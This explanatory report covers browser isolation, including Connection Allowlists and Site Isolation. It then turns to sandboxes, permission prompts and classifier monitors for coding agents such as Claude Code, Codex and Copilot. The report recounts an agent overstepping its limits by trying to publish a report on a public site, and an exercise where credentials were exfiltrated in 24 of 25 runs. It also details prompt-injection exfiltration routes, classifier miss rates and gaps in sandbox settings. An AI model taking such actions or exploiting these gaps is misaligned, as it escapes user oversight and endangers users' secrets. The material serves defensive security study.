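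The list also depends on DNS, because it identifies servers by name. An attacker who controls DNS answers can make a permitted name lead to a different server. West advises developers to list only addresses that use encrypted connections, since the attacker's server would then need a valid certificate for the name.

The proposal does not cover messages between pages. Browsers let pages in different windows or frames exchange data without a network request, so a restricted page could pass data to a cooperating page that has no allowlist, and that page could send it on. West thinks it might make sense to cover these messages later. The proposal also excludes indirect signals, such as patterns of memory or processor use that another page can observe, and West sees no sensible way to control them with a list of addresses.

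Toreini also raised the possibility that violation reports could carry data out. A script could put private data into an address that it knows the browser will block, and the browser would include that address in its report. West replied that the server chooses where reports go, so an attacker would first need control of the server's headers, and with that control could just remove the list.

The problem that Google found in 2016 also remains. A permitted host may store or forward whatever it receives, so an attacker with an account there can collect the data. Several AI agent products have leaked information this way. A site can reduce the risk by permitting only a narrow path on the host, such as `/v1/`, but this doesn't help if the attacker's account and the user's share that path.

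### Which browsers support it

Connection Allowlists is now a standard part of Chrome. Chrome (2026) lists it among the features released in version 152 on August 25, 2026. According to Report URI, sites no longer need to register for a trial. Microsoft's *Connection Allowlists* page shows that Edge also took part in the trial.

Mozilla and Apple had not taken a position on the proposal when the trial was announced in March. Report URI's documentation, updated after the release, describes the header as a Chromium feature that other browsers ignore. A site that runs generated code in its users' browsers therefore can't rely on the header to protect people who use Firefox or Safari.

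Even in Chrome, a page without the header can still connect to any address that the browser's other restrictions allow. The feature, which Chrome calls "deny-by-default", blocks unlisted addresses only once a site has sent a list. A site that sends one can break its own services. Two days after the release, Chrome's *FedCM* (2026) warned developers that a strict list could stop users from signing in through an outside identity provider.

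Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* describes an extension, now in development, that would let a page require a Connection Allowlist for anything it displays in a frame. The browser would load the framed content only if that content accepted the requirement or came with a list at least as strict. The limits would also apply to any frames and background scripts the content opened. Content supplied directly by the outer page would be treated as having accepted the requirement. An application could then put code from an AI model in a frame and set the code's network permissions from outside the frame.

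## Process sandboxing and Site Isolation: assuming the inner layer will fail

The same-origin policy works only if the browser's code applies it correctly. That code runs to millions of lines and handles pages, images and scripts from untrusted sources, so an attacker who finds a fault in it may be able to get around the policy. When Google launched Chrome, Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) called perfect code "almost impossible" in a project of that size. Chrome's developers therefore assumed that some of the code would fail and used the operating system to limit the damage. They first used it to protect the user's computer from web pages and, ten years later, to also protect each website's data from other websites.

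### The 2008 design

When Barth, Jackson and Reis wrote *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, most browsers ran as one program with one set of rights. An attacker who exploited a serious flaw in the image-decoding code, for example, could often do anything the user could, including reading documents and installing software. The paper described a browser split into separate processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart.

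One privileged browser process stores cookies and passwords, opens files and connects to the network for the user. Other processes, called renderers, turn web pages into images for the screen and run the pages' scripts. A renderer has few rights of its own and must request files and network data from the browser process. Chromium used roughly one renderer per tab.

Most of the risky work went to the renderers. To show a website's icon in a tab, the browser process downloads the image file and passes it to a renderer to decode. The renderer returns a plain grid of pixels. If the icon contains an attack on the decoder, the attacker gains control of a process that can do very little.

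The first version relied on three features of Windows. Each renderer ran with a restricted security token. Windows checks a process's token when the process tries to open a file or another protected resource, and this token failed almost every check. A job object limited the renderer's ability to start other processes or use the clipboard. A separate desktop made some loosely guarded Windows functions less useful to an attacker. The protection did not cover resources for which Windows kept no permissions. For example, many USB sticks used a file system without permissions, so an attacker who controlled a renderer could read and change everything on the stick.

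Pages sometimes need a file from the user, such as an email attachment. Chromium treated the user's choice in the file picker as permission to upload that file, and the browser process kept a record of which files each renderer was allowed to upload. The user did not have to answer a separate permission prompt, and the renderer never gained general access to the disk.

### What the design contained and what it left exposed

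To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took all 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 1, 2008, and worked out which part of Chromium each would have affected. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70.4%) would have been in a renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the harm. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and they could not classify the other five. Eight of the 11 came from poor checks on what the browser passed to the operating system. More sandboxing would not have helped with those eight, because the browser has to make requests to the operating system at some point. They acknowledged that counting vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure of security.

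They also tested the design on a real flaw they had found in Chromium before its first public test version. The software that read XML, a format for structured data, would fetch any address contained in a document and add the contents to the page. The browser process blocked their attempt to read a file from the disk this way, but it did fetch a page from another website, and the attacker's page could read the result.

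The researchers had accepted that limit. The renderer alone enforced the same-origin policy, and the browser process treated each renderer as acting for the whole web. An attacker who took over a renderer could therefore obtain every website's cookies and all the passwords saved in the browser. Stricter checks in the browser process would have broken existing sites, for example by blocking images from other servers. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default, also for compatibility, and had the user's full rights. Chromium's option to sandbox them was experimental, and users had to turn it on.

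### Why Chrome stopped trusting the renderer

Faults in the renderer kept appearing. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, an overview of the later design, developers knew of 5 to 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each release from Chrome 69 to 73. Years of training, automated testing and rewards for bug reports had not reduced the number. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, counted 94 bugs reported from 2014 to 2018 that let an attacker get around the same-origin policy and read another site's pages. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, collected 2,233 reports, disclosed between 2016 and 2025, of memory errors in all parts of Chrome and Firefox.

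Spectre, a class of attacks disclosed in January 2018, worked even without a bug in the browser. Processors save time by running instructions before they know whether the program will need them. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work affects how long later operations take, and a program can use these timings to infer the contents of memory it is not supposed to read. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2018) described a JavaScript program that read data from the browser process running it. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), McIlroy, Sevcik and Tebbi drew on their work on Chrome's JavaScript engine and concluded that no known software measure could fully protect secrets from hostile code in the same process.

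Browser makers first tried to make a shared process safe by giving scripts less precise clocks and changing how browsers translate JavaScript into machine code. Reis and colleagues judged both approaches inadequate, because scripts have many ways to measure time and the changes to translation could not cover every variant of Spectre. Some of those changes also slowed certain workloads by up to 15%. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) instead assumes that any active code can read everything in its own process. Under that assumption, checks inside a process cannot protect secret data from code running there, so the data has to be kept outside that process.

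### How Site Isolation works

Site Isolation gives each website its own renderers. Google had been working on it for years because of renderer bugs, and Spectre made it urgent. According to Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018), Chrome 67 turned it on for 99% of desktop users. Google kept the rest on the old design for a time to compare performance.

Suppose a user opens a news page that displays a frame from a shop where the user is logged in:

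1. The browser process works out the news page's site from its address and chooses a renderer that may hold pages from that site only.
2. It puts the shop's frame in a different renderer. Each renderer draws its own part of the page, and another process combines the parts, so the news site's renderer never receives the shop's content.
3. If the news page requests the shop's account data as though it were an image or a script, the browser's network code recognises the type of data and withholds it from the news site's renderer.
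4. If an attacker takes over the news site's renderer and requests the shop's cookies, the browser process refuses, because it knows which site that renderer belongs to. It can also shut the renderer down.

The third step fills a gap in the same-origin policy. The policy kept such data from the script but not always out of the renderer's memory, where a Spectre attack might reach it. The fourth step came later, with Chrome 77 in 2019. Until then, Site Isolation protected against code that could read a renderer's memory, but not fully against an attacker who controlled the renderer.

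Withholding data was difficult because many servers label their files wrongly. Chrome blocks responses in formats that often carry private data (at first HTML, XML and JSON, later also PDF), but usually only after checking that the start of the response matches its label. Reis and colleagues reported that relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, while adding the check reduced this to less than 1%. When Chrome is unsure, it delivers the response. Images, video, style sheets and scripts from other sites still enter the renderer, as the same-origin policy allows. The researchers knew of 14 bugs that exposed images or media in this way.

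The barrier also separates sites rather than origins, so a forum and a shop on two subdomains of one domain can share a process. Chrome's developers chose this because up to 13.4% of page loads used `document.domain`, the old same-origin exception for subdomains. Chromium now blocks changes to `document.domain` unless a site opts out, but its *Process Model and Site Isolation* still describes a separate process for each origin as optional.

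Reports of ways around the same-origin policy fell from nine in the six months before Site Isolation launched to two in the six months after, and Site Isolation blocked both. These numbers are small and depend on what researchers chose to look for. Reis and colleagues expected attention to shift to flaws in Site Isolation itself and to the data it did not cover.

### The cost in memory and time

Reis and colleagues measured Site Isolation's overhead over two weeks in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without it.

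| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after using the back or forward button, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

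Total memory use rose by 9 to 13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process was smaller and often closed sooner. Page loading slowed by at most 2.25% overall. Chrome hid much of the delay by keeping a spare renderer process ready and starting new ones while it waited for the network. Going back or forward slowed more, because cached pages load too quickly to hide the time needed to start a process.

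Memory overhead could be far higher for individual pages. In a laboratory test with a single tab open, one gaming site that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory. The overhead was lower for ordinary users because they had several tabs open, and frames from the same site could share a process.

The project also took five years of engineering work. It changed or added about 450,000 lines of code, with contributions from around 350 people. Even simple features, such as searching for a word on a page, needed new code, because the page's text could now be spread across several processes. Chrome did regain some performance, because putting sites in separate processes let it restore precise clocks and remove the slower JavaScript protections on desktop computers.

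### Phones and other browsers

Phones have less memory, and their operating systems often close background pages, which leaves fewer processes to share. Chrome for Android had no Site Isolation by default until 2019, when it got a reduced version. According to Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019), this version covered sites where users logged in with a password, on phones with at least 2 GB of memory, and used about 3 to 5% more memory. Chrome isolated a site after it detected the user entering a password there. It also started with a list of sites where many mobile users logged in, so that these were protected from the first visit. Google's *Improving Site Isolation for Stronger Browser Security* (2019) lists defence against hijacked renderers on Android as future work.

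Chrome has since extended Site Isolation to more sites on Android, including those where people sign in through another company's account. But Chromium's documentation says it is still unavailable on Android phones with less than 2 GB of memory, for web pages shown inside other Android apps, and in Chrome on iPhones. The iPhone version uses WebKit, Apple's browser engine, which the documentation says doesn't support Site Isolation.

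Firefox began to introduce its own version of Site Isolation in 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021). In a May entry in the bug tracker for Apple's WebKit engine, Liu (2026) proposed a test option that imitates having the feature switched on for everyone, which suggests that it was still not the default in Safari.

### From browser processes to agent sandboxes

Site Isolation moved the boundary between websites out of the renderer and into the browser process and the operating system, which a hostile page does not control. It works even if the contained code misbehaves, and desktop users did not have to configure anything, though it increased memory use by about a tenth. Chromium's developers had also considered asking users before a page could run features that made Spectre attacks easier, but saw problems with warning fatigue and with explaining the risk clearly.

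The outer layer can fail too. Zheng and colleagues describe the messages that renderers send to more privileged processes as a recurring source of sandbox escapes, because the receiving code has to handle whatever an attacker puts in them. Chrome has added another barrier inside its JavaScript engine, but *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars and Schloegel, 2025) reports 19 bugs that let an attacker bypass it. An agent sandbox has a similar weak point wherever a program outside it, such as a proxy or credential broker, accepts requests from the code inside.

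Agent sandboxes reuse many of the same mechanisms. On macOS, Claude Code and the local version of Codex use Seatbelt, a system facility that Chrome also uses to confine its renderers. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a tool based on namespaces, which give a process its own limited view of the computer's files and network. In these products, the instructions in the prompt are the inner layer and the operating system is the outer one.

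Whoever uses these mechanisms still has to decide which data should share a sandbox. An agent sandbox that protects the rest of the computer but holds several clients' code and keys together has the same weakness as Chromium's 2008 design, because hostile code in one project can read the others. Chromium (2021) described the aim for browsers as keeping sensitive data from unexpectedly entering an attacker's process. For agents, this would mean giving each project a separate sandbox with only the files and credentials it needs.

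## Claude Code: from permission prompts to an enforced boundary

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first relied on users to approve risky actions one at a time. Phones and browsers had already used permission prompts for years, and researchers had measured how people responded to them.

### Prompts on phones and in browsers

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested the list of permissions that Android then showed users before they installed an app. Google did not review apps then, so the list was meant to warn people about apps that collected private data. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know that the list existed. Of the 302 people who answered three questions about what particular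 permissions allowed, eight got all three right.

Repetition was probably part of the problem. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, and three laboratory participants said they used to read the list but had stopped. One had worried about apps that requested her location until she saw how many did. The warnings still worked sometimes, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of the permissions.

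Browsers had a similar problem with websites that asked to send notifications. *“Shhh...be quiet!”* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 800 million responses to these prompts in Chrome. Users granted 10% of the requests on desktop and 21% on Android. Google then tested a quieter prompt, a small bell icon in the address bar, on more than 40 million users. It reduced unnecessary clicks by up to 30%, while the share of requests granted fell by less than 5%.

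Chrome later added a model that predicts whether the user is likely to refuse, and Chrome shows the quiet prompt if so. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) found that 51% of surveyed users had not noticed the quiet prompt. According to Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026), Google planned a smaller notification prompt for Chrome 155 on Android, so that people could continue browsing without answering it.

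These studies are now mostly out of date. Android has since replaced the list that Felt and colleagues tested, and people do not treat every prompt alike. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) surveyed 25,706 Chrome users, and most gave a rational reason for their decision. Chrome can treat an ignored notification prompt as a refusal, and the user loses little. But a coding agent that needs permission to run a test can't continue until someone answers, so its user has a reason to approve quickly.

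### The first default

When Claude Code launched, it could read files without asking but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. A few harmless commands, such as one that prints text, were exempt. Anthropic thought this would work because the typical user was a developer who could read a command and judge its risk. It did not expect the same of office workers, so Claude Cowork, its agent for general office tasks, runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude Code's original default as "purposefully conservative", but acknowledges that nobody could start a large task and walk away.

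Signs of approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic reported an approval rate of roughly 93% in May 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported 97%. A high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they gave more thought to one large decision than to many small ones.

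Experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted Claude more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that new users let Claude work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and described the increase in interruptions as small. Anthropic considers this style of supervision fallible too, because the user has to notice when the agent goes off track. That becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands, or when several work at once.

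Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which removes nearly all prompts.

Anthropic also tested permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

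The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so developers at work might be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by the lack of risk, because that didn't change during a session.

### How the sandbox works

Anthropic's next step was an operating-system sandbox for shell commands. Suppose a developer has turned it on and asks Claude to run a project's tests, which download a package:

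1. Claude Code starts the command inside Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Every program that the command starts has the same limits.
2. The operating system lets these programs write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It refuses other writes, whatever Claude intended.
3. The programs have no direct route to the internet. On Linux they run in a network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to Claude Code's proxy.
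4. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. It compares the name of the requested host with the user's lists of allowed and denied hosts. The list of allowed hosts starts empty, so the download waits while the user decides whether to allow the host.
5. If the user agrees, the proxy connects to the host and passes the traffic through. It does not normally decrypt the traffic, so it checks where the data is going but not what the data is.

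The sandbox blocks writes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and programs, even inside the project. Users can lift this block only by turning off file limits altogether.

Because the operating system confines these commands, Claude Code can run them without asking about each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, but fewer prompts could improve security if users pay more attention to the ones that remain.

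### What the sandbox leaves open

The sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it works only if the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2, which provides a Linux environment.

A sandboxed command can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, the sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block. *Beyond permission prompts* said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Under the current defaults, a sandboxed command can read those keys, so only the network limit guards against their theft.

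Users can block access to particular files or to everything outside the project. They can also give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, which the proxy swaps for the real key in requests to approved hosts. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires an experimental setting. The cloud version, Claude Code on the web, keeps sensitive credentials outside its sandbox from the start.

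The shell sandbox does not cover Claude's own file and web tools. It also does not cover hooks (commands Claude Code runs automatically at set points) or local MCP servers, which have the user's full access. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. If the user has turned off permission prompts, it recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox runtime.

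A command can also run outside the sandbox. Some programs do not work inside it, so when a command fails, Claude may ask to rerun it without the limits. In Manual mode, the user decides, but a rule the user has already written to allow the command also approves the rerun. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the rerun needs no approval, and the proxy also lets sandboxed commands connect to unlisted hosts. A developer who turns on the sandbox and then uses this mode to avoid prompts has, in effect, an open network. Two settings close these gaps. One forbids runs outside the sandbox, and the other, `strictAllowlist`, makes the proxy refuse every unlisted host.

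Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use an approved host name to reach a different host, because the proxy checks the name but does not normally inspect encrypted traffic. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can also let a program send data out through the approved host itself.

Until version 2.1.284, released in autumn 2026, the proxy also connected to whatever address an approved name led to, even if that address belonged to the user's own computer. DNS rebinding attacks had exploited the same weakness in browsers. The proxy now refuses an approved name that leads only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses, unless the user has also allowed the address. It still permits names that lead to a private company network.

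### Auto mode

Many users avoided prompts without turning on the sandbox, which takes some setting up and can stop programs from working. Anthropic built auto mode for them. It replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. A filter checks files, web pages and other material that Claude reads. If something looks like a prompt injection, the filter adds a warning before the text reaches Claude.
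2. When Claude uses a read-only tool or edits a file in the project, Claude Code normally allows the action without consulting the classifier. Developers can review the edits later through version control.
3. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is meant to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it examines the case again with more reasoning.
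4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. Claude therefore can't argue it into a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks useful information. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't check whether Claude looked up the number or made it up.

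According to Anthropic, the classifier by default trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories already connected to that folder. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest rules, such as those that allow any Python program to run, because they would let commands skip the classifier's check.

In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. A network allowlist would also have blocked it, but only if the list excluded that site, which many developers need for their work.

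Users can combine auto mode with the sandbox. Claude then submits each command with a list of the hosts it needs, and the classifier reviews the command and the hosts together. If the classifier approves, the proxy opens those hosts for that command only. This is narrower than a user's approval, which lasts at least until the end of the session.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose November edition covers version 2.1.322, says that interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. Sessions that developers start from scripts still begin in Manual mode. The sandbox is still optional, so most new users now rely by default on a second model's judgement rather than an enforced boundary.

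### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Quick check alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

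The full check caught about 83% of the real overeager actions and interrupted very little harmless work. The extra reasoning removed most false alarms, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test, so from sampling error alone, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%, rather than the measured 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

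Anthropic originally described auto mode as an improvement for people who skipped all permission checks, and arguably a step back for those who reviewed every action carefully. The experiment with paid testers suggested that the careful group might be small. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it performed no worse as sessions grew longer. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

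Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, then tried to get around the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in everyday use should be lower.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows much more about the models' own resistance than about what the classifier adds.

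Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though it is less conclusive. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work, and another AI model judged how serious the harm was.

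Together, the figures are good evidence that auto mode is safer than the old prompts as people actually used them, but it does not replace the sandbox. An attacker who can try repeatedly could exploit even a 7% miss rate, and Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, "not an isolation boundary".

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them let code run before the user had consented to anything.

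When a developer first opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. But a project can contain its own Claude Code settings, including hooks, and Claude Code loaded these settings at startup, before it asked. In the simplest case, an attacker could put a hook in a repository and wait for a developer to open a copy, perhaps only to review a proposed change. The hook would then run automatically with the developer's access to files and the network.

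All three vulnerabilities arose because Claude Code let a project's settings start programs before the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user to decide whether to trust the project before it processes the settings. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

More broadly, the settings that control the agent can come with the material it should be protected from. With Content Security Policy, by contrast, a website's server sends the policy, and a script injected into the page cannot loosen it. Claude Code has gradually moved toward this arrangement. For example, a project's settings can't turn off the sandbox's file limits. But until version 2.1.285, from autumn 2026, a project could override a user's ban on running commands outside the sandbox.

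### The February 2026 exercise

In the February 2026 test, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Waiting for the employee's consent would not have helped, because the employee had already agreed to run the researcher's prompt. Anthropic's engineers wrote that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

In the discussion afterwards, staff created another risk by sharing the working prompt in company Slack channels that some of Anthropic's internal agents could read. Anthropic added a distinctive piece of text to the conversation so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

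Anthropic had concluded that only file and network limits would have worked, but it has since tightened auto mode too. The classifier is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for it. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule should block these transfers in auto mode, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does.

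Turning on the sandbox would not fully solve the problem either. Under the default settings, a command could still read the credentials file. In Manual mode, the proxy would hold the connection to the unfamiliar address and prompt the employee, who had just been persuaded that the task was routine. To take that decision away from the employee, an administrator would have to turn on the sandbox, block access to the credentials and set the proxy to refuse unlisted hosts without prompting.

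## OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot: cloud agents with the network closed or limited

Claude Code first ran on developers' own computers and relied on the developers to approve each risky step. OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025 as a cloud service that ran each task in its own container, without internet access while the model was working. At first, users could not enable internet access.

OpenAI ran Codex without a network connection partly to stop people from using it to attack other computers. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), an agent with a connection could also flood a server with requests by mistake, delete data from a remote database or come across hostile instructions on the web. Without a connection, prompt injection could come only from the user's repository, the packages it depends on and anything else the user had put in the environment. OpenAI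 reported that the model ignored 98% of injected instructions in its tests. The examples it gave were mild, such as ending a task early or printing a set phrase, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would respond to attempts to steal data.

### A setup phase and an agent phase

Because most projects need to download packages, Codex cloud divides each task into two phases:

1. In the setup phase, Codex copies the repository into the container and runs a setup script with full internet access. The script can download packages and use any secrets the user has configured, such as access keys.
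2. Codex then removes those secrets and, by default, turns off the connection.
3. In the agent phase, the model starts work. It reads the bug report, edits files and runs tests with the packages already in place.

This withholds the configured secrets and the open network while the model reads strangers' text. But packages can run code as they install during the setup phase, when the network is open and the secrets are available. A malicious package could therefore steal the secrets before the model has read anything. Codex also can't remove a key that a developer has saved in the repository.

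Users have to work out in advance what a task will need. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the agent could not install a project's packages. Other users recommended the setup script, and one complained that OpenAI's documentation did not explain it well.

### Settings for the agent phase

In June 2025 OpenAI let users turn on internet access for the agent phase. Developers had requested this since the launch, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*. Internet access allowed Codex to install a missing package during a task or run tests that needed a company's trial server. Users choose the setting for each environment, so opening the network for one project does not open it for the others.

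| Setting | Where the agent's code can connect |
|---|---|
| Off (default) | Nowhere |
| On, with the preset "None" | Only to domains the user enters |
| On, with "Common dependencies" | To 71 domains chosen by OpenAI, and any the user adds |
| On, with "All (unrestricted)" | To any domain |

Users can also restrict requests by method, which specifies the action the server should perform. GET retrieves a page or file, HEAD retrieves only the headers that would come with it, and OPTIONS retrieves a list of the methods the server accepts. Codex can allow these three and block the rest, including POST, which usually sends data, and DELETE, which is used to remove something from the server.

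The limit stops ordinary uploads but allows most downloads. It would have blocked the script in the bug report example, which uses POST, even if the attacker's server had been on the list. It also makes an agent less likely to change or delete remote data by mistake.

A GET request can still carry data out, because the server receives the whole address, which can contain information. Willison's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how, in 2023, an injected instruction could make ChatGPT display an image whose address contained private data. Loading the image sent the data to whoever ran the server. OpenAI responded by checking image addresses before displaying the images.

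Some servers also change data in response to GET requests, as browser makers found when they designed CORS. Limiting requests to certain HTTP methods is a useful second restriction, but it offers little protection if an attacker controls one of the permitted servers.

### What the list of common dependencies lets through

Willison thought it sensible to leave internet access off by default but had doubts about the 71-domain preset. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that the preset was risky because it included the whole domain of a large cloud-hosting service, where customers could run their own servers. In a demonstration, he used a hostile bug report to take control of a Codex container through this permission, exposing the container's source code and settings.

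Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on June 10, 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. The domain was still on the list in May 2026. That month, the security company PromptArmor rated the preset high risk and wrote that the attack still worked (*Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, 2026). OpenAI warns in its documentation that turning on internet access can lead to stolen code or secrets, so it may regard this as a risk users accept when they change the default.

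That defence would be fair if users could easily judge the risk. But someone who picks a list called "Common dependencies" probably expects it to contain places to download packages, not servers that strangers can rent. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error", which makes a ready-made list attractive. PromptArmor points out that attackers know many users have the same list, so they have a reason to look for weak entries.

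Removing one domain would not fully solve the problem. PromptArmor also warns about npm, the main JavaScript package registry, because it accepts content from users. Google's 2016 study found the same weakness in long CSP lists.

Rehberger recommends that users who need a connection allow only the exact domains they want Codex to reach. PromptArmor prefers to leave access off or, where a task needs it, to start from an empty list and create a separate environment for each use. OpenAI's own practice is closer to this advice than to its preset. In the sample settings OpenAI published from its internal use of Codex, the only automatically approved destinations are a Microsoft sign-in server and OpenAI's own domains. The settings also block a public text-sharing site.

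### Users who could not connect

Other users had the opposite complaint. In *Codex missing internet access controls*, a forum thread from June 2025, people objected when the new internet setting disappeared from their accounts. One said the setting was the only reason they used Codex instead of its competitors.

Another thread, *Codex with 'unrestricted internet access' are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, reports that Codex could reach common package sites but none of the developers' own domains, even with full access turned on. The developers concluded that a hidden list was still in force and asked OpenAI either to explain it or to offer real outbound access. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread.

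A third discussion, *Codex internet access not working*, suggests that some failures had a different cause. Users had allowed particular hosts but could not reach them in the agent phase. One replied that programs had to send their traffic through Codex's proxy, which some do only if the developer configures them to, and asked OpenAI to document this. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* confirms that all outbound traffic passes through a proxy. Another user tried to use the proxy and still could not connect, so missing proxy configuration doesn't explain every case.

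In these accounts, developers could not tell whether a rule, a fault or their own program had stopped a connection. Someone in that position may try allowing all connections to see whether that helps. The accounts come from a few users, so they do not show how often Codex blocked legitimate work.

### GitHub Copilot's firewall

GitHub's coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, reports blocked connections more clearly. It works on a hosted machine and submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that people can review before accepting. If the agent's firewall blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then decide whether the project needs that address or the command should not have tried to reach it. Copilot gives no such warning when the agent sends data to an approved address.

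The firewall is on by default, but it is looser than Codex's default. According to GitHub, it always allows the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub, and a recommended allowlist adds:

- package sites for common operating systems and programming languages
- container registries, which distribute ready-made software environments
- certificate authorities, which help programs check encrypted connections
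- sites from which Copilot can download a web browser for testing

Copilot can therefore install a missing package during a task without anyone changing its settings. But every new user starts with a long list of allowed services, some of which accept content from the public. Codex users get such a list only if they choose it.

In July 2025 GitHub made it easier for projects to add hosts, drop the recommended list or turn the firewall off. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisation administrators can now also control these choices for the whole organisation. By default, though, each repository's administrators still decide whether to use the firewall and can add their own entries. A company that wants one strict list has to take these choices away from individual projects.

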